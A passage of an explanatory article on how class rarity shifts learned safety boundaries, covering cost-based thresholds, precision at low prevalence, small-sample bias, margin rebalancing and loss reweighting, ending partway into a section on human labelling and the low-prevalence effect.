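# Where learned boundaries between safe and unsafe fall when unsafe examples are rare

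## What is a learned safety boundary, and when is it too permissive?

A learned safety boundary is the line that a classifier draws between inputs it treats as safe and those it treats as unsafe. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Engineers use classifiers to stop fraudulent card payments, remove harmful posts and keep robots from driving into things. Unsafe examples are scarce in all of these settings, since most payments are honest and most robot runs end without a crash. Drummond and Holte observe in *Severe Class Imbalance* that learning algorithms trained on such data often produce classifiers that do little more than predict the common class. Such a classifier lets through most of what it was built to stop. Whether that makes its boundary too permissive depends on where the boundary should lie, and there is more than one reasonable answer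 to that.

### From a score to a decision

A bank might screen card payments with a classifier that gives each payment a *score*, a number that rises with the likelihood of fraud. The bank picks a *threshold* and flags any payment that scores above it. The *boundary* is the set of payments whose score exactly equals the threshold, so the bank can move the boundary by changing the threshold, without retraining the classifier.

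Fraud is the unsafe class here. It is also the "positive" class, by the convention Weiss follows in *Mining with Rarity* of giving that name to the rare class. The bank can make two mistakes. A *miss* is a fraudulent payment that goes through, and the miss rate is the share of fraudulent payments that go through. A *false alarm* is an honest payment that the bank flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest payments that it flags. The two rates therefore have different denominators. A *permissive* boundary lets more fraud through than a *cautious* one but flags fewer honest customers.

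*Prevalence* is the share of cases that are unsafe. It can differ between the training data, the data engineers use to set the threshold (calibration), and the traffic the classifier receives in use. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guardrail classifiers that screen text for language models, evaluated its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, a prevalence of 50%, which is far higher than in most services. The study gives two thresholds for each classifier. The first best balances catching harmful records with passing harmless ones. The second is set at the lowest score of any known harmful record, so that the classifier misses none of them. Both thresholds are applied to the same scores, but the resulting boundaries can be far apart.

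Scores can be on any scale, but the most useful is a *calibrated probability*, where, for example, a tenth of all payments scored 0.1 turn out to be fraudulent. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling cases apart. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns every case the average rate. The paper also points out that a decision-maker with one fixed threshold needs little calibration, only that cases scored above the threshold have a true risk above it and cases scored below it have a true risk below it.

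### What each mistake costs

Suppose a payment has a calibrated probability *q* of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs *q* × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging it costs (1 − *q*) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. The bank should flag the payment when flagging is the cheaper of the two:

(1 − *q*) × C_FA < *q* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*q* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

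*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived this rule in a general form, which weights each mistake by the extra loss it causes compared with the right decision. If the two mistakes have equal weight, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss has 99 times the weight of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses that ratio for pneumonia on chest X-rays, where a false alarm inconveniences a patient and a miss may kill one. *From Data to Decision* (2025) uses the same formula for failures in optical networks and also gives a miss more weight.

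In Elkan's example of card payments, the threshold varies widely with the amount. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $1,000 payment, a false alarm therefore costs $40 (the annoyance plus the lost fee) and a miss costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 3.8%. For a $50 payment, the two costs are $21 and $70, and the threshold is 23%. A bank that follows this rule will correctly refuse some large payments that are 95% likely to be honest.

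Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so in effect they use a probability threshold of 0.5. This treats missing an unsafe case as no worse than raising a false alarm. Where misses are worse, the default boundary is too permissive for that reason alone, however many unsafe examples the training data contained.

### A worked example with two bell curves

The rarity of unsafe cases affects the boundary through *q*. Suppose each case produces a single reading *x*. Readings from safe cases follow a bell curve centered on −1, and readings from unsafe cases follow one centered on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the classes perfectly.

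At a reading of *x*, the unsafe curve is e^(2*x*) times as high as the safe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is unsafe are this ratio times the odds before anyone took the reading:

odds of unsafe = e^(2*x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the prevalence in use. With equal costs the best boundary lies where the odds are even, at

*x* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / 2.

This is a special case of a formula from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people decide whether a faint signal is present. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the formula for any prevalence and any payoffs. Unequal penalties for misses and false alarms subtract ln(C_miss / C_FA) / 2 from the result.

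| Prevalence in use | Cost of a miss | Best boundary | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | same as a false alarm | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 93% |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 99.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |

The third row looks like a broken classifier, since it misses nine unsafe cases in ten. Yet the calculation used the exact curves, and no other boundary makes fewer mistakes. A case with a reading of +1 looks exactly like a typical unsafe case. At 1% prevalence it is still 93% likely to be safe, because safe cases are so numerous that their stragglers outnumber the typical unsafe ones. (A classifier that has to estimate the curves from a handful of unsafe examples can suffer a further shift, on top of this one.)

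Among 10,000 cases, 100 of them unsafe, even this best boundary makes about 95 errors, barely fewer than the 100 made by calling everything safe. Drummond and Holte studied similar pairs of bell curves and also found that a classifier's advantage shrinks as one class becomes rarer. When the classes were balanced, their classifier avoided 80% of the errors made by always predicting the more common class. It avoided only half of them at an imbalance of about 10 to 1, and a quarter at about 50 to 1.

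The shape of the curves determines how fast the advantage disappears. It disappears sooner when the tails are fatter. In one of Drummond and Holte's cases, the best classifier was no better than the trivial rule at a class imbalance of 8 to 1. With two overlapping flat distributions, the advantage does not shrink at all, because each class has a region where the other never occurs. The worked example therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its 90% is not an estimate of the typical miss rate for real systems.

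In the last row of the table, the boundary returns to 0 because treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm exactly offsets a prevalence of 1%. Drummond and Holte say that, in general, only an imbalance of about the same size between the harms of the two errors can cancel a severe class imbalance. One of them had worked on a case where that was plausible, the detection of failing train wheels. They add that giving misses such a high weight produces many false alarms. Here the boundary at 0 catches 84 of the 100 unsafe cases and flags about 1,570 safe ones.

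Psychologists would call the boundary at 2.3 "conservative", which can be confusing. In *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, a "conservative" listener is less likely to report a signal, so a conservative boundary is a permissive one. Locke and Robinson use "conservatism" to mean placing the boundary between the neutral midpoint and the best position. When signals are rare, a listener with that boundary reports more of them than the ideal observer would. The terms "permissive" and "cautious" are less ambiguous.

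### Why high accuracy can go with many misses

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (1 − false alarm rate) + *p* × (1 − miss rate).

Accuracy weights the miss rate by *p*, the share of cases that are unsafe. When *p* is 1%, going from catching every unsafe case to catching none lowers accuracy by one percentage point, about as much as a one-point rise in the false alarm rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model that detects nothing is then 99% accurate. Weiss mentions a real collection of 937 satellite images, of which 41 show oil slicks. A program that called every image clean would be right 95.6% of the time.

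Trained classifiers show the effect too. Weiss reports that in his earlier study with Foster Provost of 26 data sets, classifiers were much less likely to predict the rarer class. The rules that did predict it were wrong two to three times as often as the rules for the common class. He also writes that when data were extremely skewed, practitioners often found that the classifier caught no rare cases.

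Language models can have the same problem as the decision trees of that period. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven language models predicted whether an AI agent's actions would lead to a safety violation, in office-style digital work and in simulated household tasks. Models with fairly high accuracy still missed many of the risky cases. When most of the recorded actions are harmless, a model can keep its accuracy high by classifying those correctly. Flores and colleagues warn that accuracy figures from samples with different prevalences are generally not comparable.

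One common fix is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe cases caught and the share of safe cases passed. A classifier can no longer score well by calling everything safe, but it can still score well while raising too many false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, notes that even a low false alarm rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when nearly every patient is healthy.

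### What the flagged cases contain

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of unsafe cases and has a false alarm rate of 2%, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 96.5%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would flag 95 of the 100 unsafe cases in a set of 100,000, along with 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, would be 95 out of 2,093, or about 4.5%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same classifier with the same boundary would have a precision of about 84%.

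When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate, so lowering that rate helps most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a defence against impersonation that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass. If 0.1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.4%, so more than half of its interventions still affect innocent people.

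Prevalences this low are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that prevalence, the classifier from the previous example would have a precision of about 2.3%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

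A boundary's effect in practice depends partly on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed, without running an experiment, that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the detector. If he was right, a cautious boundary with poor precision can end up as permissive as no boundary. The formula's penalty for a false alarm should include that loss of attention.

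Sometimes the designer can raise the prevalence of unsafe cases. Drummond and Holte suggest predicting failures for a whole railway car instead of a single wheel, and cite a fraud detector that judged days of phone use instead of individual calls. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions for a similar reason.

### Three standards for "too permissive"

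A boundary can be too permissive compared with the one that makes the fewest errors, the one whose errors do the least harm, or the true edge of the safe region. It is often too permissive by one of these standards but not by another.

In the bell-curve example, with 1% prevalence and a miss counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the boundary at 2.3 makes about 95 errors per 10,000 cases, the fewest possible. Because 90 of those errors are misses, together they are as bad as about 8,940 false alarms. The boundary at 0 makes nearly 1,590 errors, but together they are only as bad as about 3,140 false alarms. The boundary at 2.3 is therefore right if we count errors, but much too permissive if we weight them by severity. Someone who reports that rarity has "biased" a classifier because it misses most unsafe cases is usually weighting errors by severity, and should state how much worse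 a miss is than a false alarm.

A learned boundary can also be judged against the true edge of the safe set, which is clearest in robotics. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure for all time. It is the largest safe set. In some states outside it, the system has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes a robot that is still some distance from an obstacle but can no longer avoid hitting it, because of the robot's speed or heading or because the obstacle is moving. Suppose a robot is heading towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and cannot steer. It needs 2 metres to stop, so a learned boundary that flags it only within 1 metre of the wall is too permissive.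 That judgement doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error is or how common unsafe states are.

The stopping distance stays at 2 metres even if collisions become rarer in the training data. The shift from 0 to 2.3 that is correct in the bell-curve example would therefore be an error here. The comparison is also made separately at each point along the boundary, because a learned boundary can leave too little room at high speed and too much at low speed, and averaging over all cases may hide both errors.

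This standard is available only where the inputs determine the outcome. Derajić computes the edge from a model of the robot and its surroundings, so the result is only as accurate as that model. A bank can't compute such an edge, because an honest payment and a fraudulent one can look identical in every recorded detail. At best, it can estimate the probability of fraud and decide how costly a missed fraud would be.

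## Why does a shortage of unsafe examples move the boundary?

In the bell-curve example, the boundary at 2.3 made the fewest errors because the calculation used the exact curves. A real classifier has to estimate the curves from training examples, usually with very few unsafe ones, and its estimation errors tend to push the boundary further towards the unsafe side than prevalence justifies. The size of this extra shift depends on the number of unsafe examples, the number of features and the training method.

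### The gap between the nearest examples

Suppose safe readings follow a bell curve centered on −4 and unsafe readings follow one centered on +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves barely overlap, so most training sets have a gap between the highest safe reading and the lowest unsafe one. A *support vector machine*, a classifier that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, puts the boundary halfway across this gap.

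A large sample reaches further into the tail of its distribution than a small one. The highest of 1,000 safe examples lies on average 3.24 above the center of its class, while the lowest of 10 unsafe examples lies on average only 1.54 below the center of its own. The midpoint between these two average positions is at 0.85, on the unsafe side.

| Safe examples | Unsafe examples | Highest safe reading | Lowest unsafe reading | Midpoint | Boundary with fewest errors |
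|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −2.46 | 2.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.76 | 2.46 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The readings and midpoints are averages over many samples. The last column assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that unsafe examples are as common in use as in training. Under those assumptions, the best boundary for these two curves is ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / 8, where *p* is the fraction of examples that are unsafe.

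At 100 safe examples to each unsafe one, prevalence justifies a shift of 0.58. The other 0.27 in the second row comes from having only 10 unsafe examples, and it vanishes when there is 100 times as much data. So the boundary depends on both the ratio and the absolute count. The close match in the third row is a coincidence, because the midpoint rule doesn't use prevalence. The extra 0.27 raises the miss rate from about 0.03% to 0.08%, which is still tiny only because these classes are so far apart.

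Clifford, Erskine and colleagues (2024) describe the problem with a ranking argument in *Learning Confidence Bounds for Classification with Imbalanced Data*. If a new case comes from the same distribution as *N* training cases, it has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being further from the center of the class than all of them, because each of the *N* + 1 cases is equally likely to be the furthest. That chance is 9% for 10 unsafe examples and 0.1% for 1,000 safe ones. They argue that the boundary should leave more room on the side with fewer examples, and they calculate how much from bounds on each class's spread. Their method adjusts a trained classifier. It works best when that classifier separates the classes well, and they recommend retraining when it doesn't.

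### Small-sample bias in logistic regression

Logistic regression has a similar problem, even though it uses all the examples, not just the nearest ones. It multiplies the features of a case by learned weights, adds the results and a constant (the *intercept*), and converts the total into a probability. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied the method because political scientists use it to predict wars. Each of their 303,814 observations was a pair of countries in a given year, and in only 1,042 of them was the pair at war. They found that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events.

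A footnote in their paper separates the two shifts. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the boundary with the fewest errors is at

(*m*₀ + *m*₁) / 2 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the centers of the safe and unsafe curves. The second term is the shift that prevalence justifies. A classifier has to replace the two centers with averages from its training data. Those averages have no bias, but dividing by the distance between them introduces one. If the estimated distance is too small, the second term grows by more than it would shrink if the distance were too large by the same amount. On average, then, the estimated boundary lies too far towards the unsafe side.

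This effect is small in the earlier example, where the centers are at −1 and +1. If the training data contain 1,000 cases, 10 of them unsafe, the average boundary moves by about 0.06 in addition to the 2.3 that prevalence justifies. Boundaries learned from individual samples typically differ from that average by about 0.2, so chance variation between samples matters more here than bias.

King and Zeng also give a rough formula for the bias in the intercept, for a model with one feature whose weight is fixed at 1:

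bias ≈ (*p* − 0.5) / (*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

where *n* is the number of training cases. When unsafe cases are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of unsafe examples. Ten unsafe examples give a bias of about −0.05, which lowers the estimated odds by 5%. The result is almost the same whether there are a thousand safe examples or a million. Collecting more safe examples does very little to reduce this bias.

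There is a second source of error. Even with unbiased weights, a probability calculated from a single best estimate ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the estimated probability is 2%, but the true log-odds could be somewhat higher or lower. Moving up raises the probability by more than moving down lowers it, so the average over the plausible values is above 2%. King and Zeng approximate the missing amount as

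(0.5 − *q*) × *q* × (1 − *q*) × *V*

where *q* is the estimated probability and *V* is the variance of the estimated log-odds. If *V* is 0.5, the 2% becomes about 2.5%.

Their full correction removes the bias in the weights and then adds this amount. In simulations with one feature, where 2.8% of cases were events, the largest change in any estimated probability averaged about 3 percentage points with 500 cases and 1 point with 2,000. With 20,000 cases, of which only 0.15% (about 30) were events, it was still 1.8 points.

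The correction can overshoot. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) points out that ordinary logistic regression gives an average predicted probability exactly equal to the share of events in its training data, so it can't be underestimating every case. King and Zeng's simulations fit with this. The intercept was too low, but the weight on the feature was too high, which partly compensated.

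Puhr and colleagues illustrate the overshoot with David Firth's closely related correction. Suppose 5 of 100 cases in one group and 1 of 5 in another are events. Ordinary logistic regression estimates event probabilities of 5% and 20%. Firth's method, which here is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group, estimates 5.4% and 25%. Its average prediction is 11.6% higher than the observed event rate. The method King and Zeng prefer has twice the average bias of Firth's. King and Zeng accepted some bias because their estimates had smaller squared errors overall.

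This matters for a boundary based on costs. With a threshold of 5.2%, the bank would let the larger group through under the ordinary estimate but flag all 100 cases under Firth's. The bank could compare the ordinary boundary with the observed rate in each group or with a less biased estimate of the weights, and that choice determines whether the boundary counts as too permissive. Puhr and colleagues propose two ways to restore the correct average while keeping most of Firth's benefit. One re-estimates the intercept afterwards, giving 4.86% for the larger group and 22.82% for the smaller. The other adds a variable that marks the artificial cases, giving 5.16% and 16.83%.

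Adding features makes the small-sample problem worse because it leaves fewer unsafe examples per weight. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events (here, unsafe examples) for each variable in the model, and up to 50 if the analyst also uses the data to choose the variables. By that rule, a classifier with 500 image features would need at least 5,000 unsafe examples, and few safety classifiers have close to that many.

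### When there are almost as many features as examples

With that many features, a linear classifier can often separate its training data perfectly. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out where the boundary falls in that case.

Their model extends the bell-curve example to *d* features. Each class forms a round Gaussian cloud whose center lies *s* standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centers. A larger *s* means a stronger signal. The classifier is a support vector machine, which scores each case by projecting it onto a learned direction and adding an intercept *b*. It flags cases that score above 0 as unsafe. Training sets the direction and intercept to make the margin *κ* as wide as possible, where every unsafe training case scores at least *κ* and every safe one scores at most −*κ*.

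In the theory, the number of training cases *n* and the number of features *d* grow in a fixed ratio. If *n*/*d* is below a critical value, a linear boundary can almost certainly separate the training data. The learned direction still differs from the true direction, because the classifier uses some of its features to fit noise. The alignment between the two directions, *r*, lies between 0 and 1.

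On new cases, unsafe scores follow a bell curve centered on *rs* + *b*, and safe scores follow one centered on −*rs* + *b*. On training cases, the classifier pushes any score that would have fallen short of the margin up to it, so a large share of the scores end up exactly at the margin. The training data therefore appear perfectly separated, even though the two curves overlap.

There is a limit to this pushing. The squared distance that scores move, averaged over all the training cases, can't exceed an amount that grows with *d*/*n*. Moving a single unsafe score uses as much of this budget as moving a single safe one, but there are far fewer unsafe scores to move. The widest margin therefore comes from pushing the unsafe scores hard and leaving most of the safe ones alone. This makes *b* negative, and new unsafe cases, which get no push, fall close to the boundary or on the wrong side of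 it. The two error rates approach

miss rate = Φ(−*rs* − *b*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*rs* + *b*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 training cases with 4,000 features, a training prevalence of 15% and a signal strength of 1.75. More than half of the unsafe training scores lay at the margin. Solving their equations for these settings gives *r* ≈ 0.72 and *b* ≈ −0.60. The table compares the resulting boundary with three others, assuming that prevalence is also 15% in use.

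| Direction | Intercept | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | fewest errors | 10% | 1.2% |
| Learned | as learned | 25% | 3.1% |
| Learned | fewest errors | 28% | 2.6% |
| Learned | zero | 10% | 10% |

The learned boundary misses 25% of unsafe cases, compared with 10% for the best possible one. The extra misses come from the poor learned direction, along which the two classes are closer together, and not from the intercept. Given that direction, the intercept with the fewest errors would be slightly more permissive, so the learned intercept is nearly right by that standard. It is too permissive only if misses are worse than false alarms.

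As the share of unsafe examples in the training data falls towards zero, the miss rate rises towards 100% and the false alarm rate falls towards zero. Lyu and colleagues also found this in smaller simulations, with 100 training cases and 200 features. Even the ideal boundary at 2.3 missed 90% of unsafe cases, so a miss rate near 100% doesn't alone show that the boundary has moved too far.

The piling up also occurs outside simulations. Lyu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three real data sets:

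- 953 blood cells described by the activity of 2,000 genes, with 20% in the rarer class;
- 555 photographs of dogs and deer, described by 512 features from an image network, with 10% deer;
- 6,377 film reviews, described by 768 features from the language model BERT, with 2% negative.

In all three, the training scores looked like bell curves cut off at the margin, and accuracy on new cases was lower for the rarer class. In a presentation later that year, Lyu and colleagues showed the same pattern in a classifier that used the internal activations of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to tell truthful answers, the rarer class, from false ones.

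These examples resemble modern practice, in which engineers often freeze a large pretrained network and train only a final linear layer on their own labels. Lyu and colleagues did this with the photographs and reviews. The theory doesn't cover networks that also learn their features from the imbalanced data. It also assumes that the features are uncorrelated within each class, and for correlated features there is only a conjecture.

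### Widening the margin on the unsafe side

One remedy, *margin rebalancing*, requires a wider margin for unsafe examples than for safe ones. Every unsafe training case must score at least *τκ*, and every safe case must score at most −*κ*. Setting *τ* to 1 gives the ordinary support vector machine. Researchers tried unequal margins on the perceptron, an early linear classifier, and on support vector machines before others adapted them for deep networks.

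Lyu and colleagues prove that changing *τ* has no effect on the learned direction. It only moves the intercept:

*b*(*τ*) = *b*(1) + *κ*(1) × (*τ* − 1) / (*τ* + 1).

An engineer can therefore get exactly the same result by training once and moving the threshold afterwards. The formula also limits how far *τ* can move the boundary. Even a very large *τ* adds at most *κ*(1), at which point the boundary touches the nearest safe training examples. When unsafe examples are extremely rare, the best boundary can lie beyond that point, where no positive *τ* can reach it.

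The best *τ* depends on the goal. Lyu and colleagues minimize *balanced error*, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. In their model, this means choosing *τ* so that *b* is 0 and the two rates are equal. When unsafe examples are rare, the best *τ* grows roughly in proportion to the square root of 1/*p*, where *p* is the training prevalence. An earlier method for deep networks, the label-distribution-aware margin loss of 2019, used the fourth root of 1/*p*.

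The square root describes how *τ* should grow, but it is a poor way to set *τ* in a particular case. In the 10,000-case simulation, it gives a *τ* of 2.6 (the square root of 1/0.15), which would leave a miss rate of 14% and a false alarm rate of 7%. The exact formula gives a *τ* of about 4.4, which brings both rates to 10%.

Using balanced error also assumes that a miss is far worse than a false alarm when unsafe examples are rare. At a prevalence of 1% in use, it counts one miss as 99 times as bad as one false alarm. In the simulation, moving *b* to 0 cuts misses from 25% to 10% but raises the overall error rate from about 6% to 10%. A bank that considers a missed fraud only five times as bad as a false alarm should not use balanced error to set its boundary at a prevalence of 1%.

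Rebalancing also leaves the scores badly calibrated. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and 500 features, Lyu and colleagues used the best *τ* and converted scores to probabilities in the standard way. As the training prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, the calibration error rose from 0.001 to 0.18 because the predicted probabilities were too high. Applying the cost formula's threshold directly to such scores would produce too many false alarms.

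How much rebalancing can help depends on the signal strength and on *K*, the number of features per unsafe training example. Lyu and colleagues studied what happens as the data grow very large, unsafe examples become very rare and the signal gets stronger. Their theorem has three cases.

| Signal | Condition | Ordinary margin (*τ* = 1) | Best choice of *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | *s*² well above *K* | both error rates near 0 | both error rates near 0 |
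| Moderate | *s*² between √*K* and *K* | misses nearly everything | both error rates near 0 |
| Low | *s*² well below √*K* | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

As a rough example, ignoring constant factors, a classifier with 10,000 features and 100 unsafe examples has a *K* of 100. The signal is then high if *s* is above 10, moderate if it is between about 3 and 10, and low if it is below about 3.

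The middle row is the strongest evidence in the theory for a boundary that is too permissive. The learned direction can separate the classes almost perfectly, but with the ordinary intercept, the model classifies nearly every unsafe case as safe. Moving the boundary would reduce the total number of errors, even if both kinds of error count equally.

In the bottom row, moving the boundary does not help because the learned direction is mostly noise. This can happen even when the true classes are well separated. With *s* = 3, a classifier using the true direction could keep both error rates near 0.1%. But a support vector machine with too few unsafe examples to find that direction does no better than chance by balanced error, whatever its margins. Improving on this requires more unsafe examples, fewer features or better features.

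### Why reweighting the loss can fail

Many engineers would first try the simpler approach of giving each unsafe example more weight in training. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the classifier to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how badly it fits the training data. If safe examples outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, multiplying the loss on each unsafe example by 99 gives the two classes equal influence.

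This weighting works for ordinary logistic regression on overlapping classes, where some training cases always remain on the wrong side of the boundary. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) explains that weighting can fail once a classifier fits every training case correctly. The loss then approaches zero, and multiplying it by 99 still leaves it close to zero.

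For a training case that is on the correct side by a fairly large score *m*, the usual loss is about e^(−*m*). A weight of 99 changes this to e^(−(*m* − 4.6)), because the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6. The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 points from the case's score. Gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making all the scores larger, without moving the boundary. The 4.6 points still matter when typical scores reach 10, but hardly matter when they reach 1,000. In the long run, the boundary settles where it would have without weights, at the position with the widest margin.

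Several more elaborate changes to the loss have the same weakness. Mor and Carmon compare the following methods for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent until the loss reaches zero.

| Method | Does it move a two-class boundary? |
|---|---|
| Give unsafe examples more weight | No |
| Add a fixed offset to each class's score during training (the logit-adjusted loss) | No |
| Divide each class's score by its own factor (class-dependent temperature) | No |
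| Divide the difference between the scores by a factor for the true class (margin adjustment) | Yes |
| Train normally, then shift the intercept | Yes |

A fixed offset, like a weight, has less effect as the scores grow. Class-dependent temperature gives neither class an advantage when there are only two, because safe and unsafe examples both depend on the same rescaled difference between the scores. It can have an effect with three or more classes. Margin adjustment works because it multiplies the required margin, so the unsafe class keeps its advantage however large the scores become.

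Mor and Carmon's model also has Gaussian classes, but the number of features grows while the number of examples stays fixed. Their formulas show that extra safe examples can raise the miss rate. When the two classes have equal signals, set to 1 on their scale, and the classifier has no intercept, training on five examples of each class gives a miss rate of about 6%. With five unsafe examples and 500 safe ones, the rate rises to 41%, because noise from the safe examples outweighs the little that the classifier has learned about the unsafe ones. Well-chosen margins lower the rate to 1.3%, which is below the original 6%, so the extra safe examples now help.

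Without an intercept, margin adjustment has to change the classifier's direction, unlike in Lyu and colleagues' version. An ordinary classifier that learns an intercept does even worse in this model. Unless the classes are the same size, its error rate on the worst class approaches 100% as the number of features grows.

Mor and Carmon tested these predictions on small photographs from up to ten categories, with as few as five examples in the rarest. The results mostly matched the predictions when they trained a nonlinear classifier on fixed features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, but only partly when they retrained CLIP itself. With retraining, class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment but was more sensitive to its settings. The theory is a good reason to distrust class weights in a large model trained until it fits its data perfectly. It is less informative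 about a model that stops training early or can't fit every example. Comparing resampling with moving the threshold requires experiments.

### Rare kinds of failure

Unlike the single cloud of unsafe cases described so far, real failures come in several kinds, and some are much rarer than others. A bank may have thousands of examples of payments with stolen cards but only a few of customers tricked into paying a criminal. A boundary that is well placed for fraud in general can miss almost all cases of the rarer kind.

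Suppose each payment has two readings, and legitimate payments are centered on zero in both. Stolen-card fraud raises the first reading by 4 standard deviations. Scams, which are rarer, raise only the second, also by 4. A classifier whose fraud examples are almost all stolen-card fraud will learn to use the first reading and ignore the second. With the threshold at 2, it misses 2.3% of stolen-card fraud and 97.7% of scams, and flags 2.3% of legitimate payments. If scams are 2% of all fraud, the overall miss rate is only about 4%.

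Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because scams look exactly like honest payments on the first reading. To catch half of the scams, the bank would have to flag half of all honest payments. A boundary that used both readings would catch nearly all of the scams. The boundary that uses only the first reading is therefore far more permissive toward scams than it needs to be, even though it looks excellent for fraud as a whole.

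Standard measures can hide the problem. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, merged the many categories in each of 16 data sets into two classes, one common and one rare. They made each subtype within the rare class half the size of the one before, trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and checked how closely the overall result tracked the result for each subtype.

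Across the data sets, overall balanced accuracy correlated at 0.97 with performance on the largest rare subtype, but only at 0.56 with performance on the smallest. Two other common measures gave similar results. An engineer who chose the classifier with the best overall balanced accuracy would mostly be selecting for performance on the most common kind of failure.

Rebalancing the rare class as a single group made this worse. For the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, the gap between its two correlations grew from about 0.44 to 0.70 after resampling or reweighting. For the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of unsafe cases caught, the gap barely changed in most comparisons.

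These correlations aren't miss rates, and some of the gap may be noise, since one data set had only three examples in its rare class. The smallest subtypes also weren't always the hardest to detect. When Bellinger and colleagues weighted every subtype equally in the evaluation, scores fell for about half of the data sets but rose for a few.

Equal weights brought the two correlations for balanced accuracy closer together, to 0.88 and 0.69. Equal weights can be assigned only if someone knows which subtype each unsafe case belongs to. Bellinger and colleagues knew because they had built the classes themselves, but a bank can't give extra weight to a kind of fraud it has not yet recognized.

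## Do the labels themselves miss rare failures?

The calculations so far assume that every training example has the correct label. Labels come either from people who judge each case or from later events, such as a customer disputing a payment. Both sources can record an unsafe case as safe. A classifier trained on such labels tends to be too permissive. Its engineers may not notice, because they usually test it against labels from the same source.

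### The low-prevalence effect

People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. They have studied it mostly through *visual search*, in which a participant looks for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, among other objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which lower prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

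A higher miss rate could mean that people see the targets less clearly or that they have moved their boundary. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

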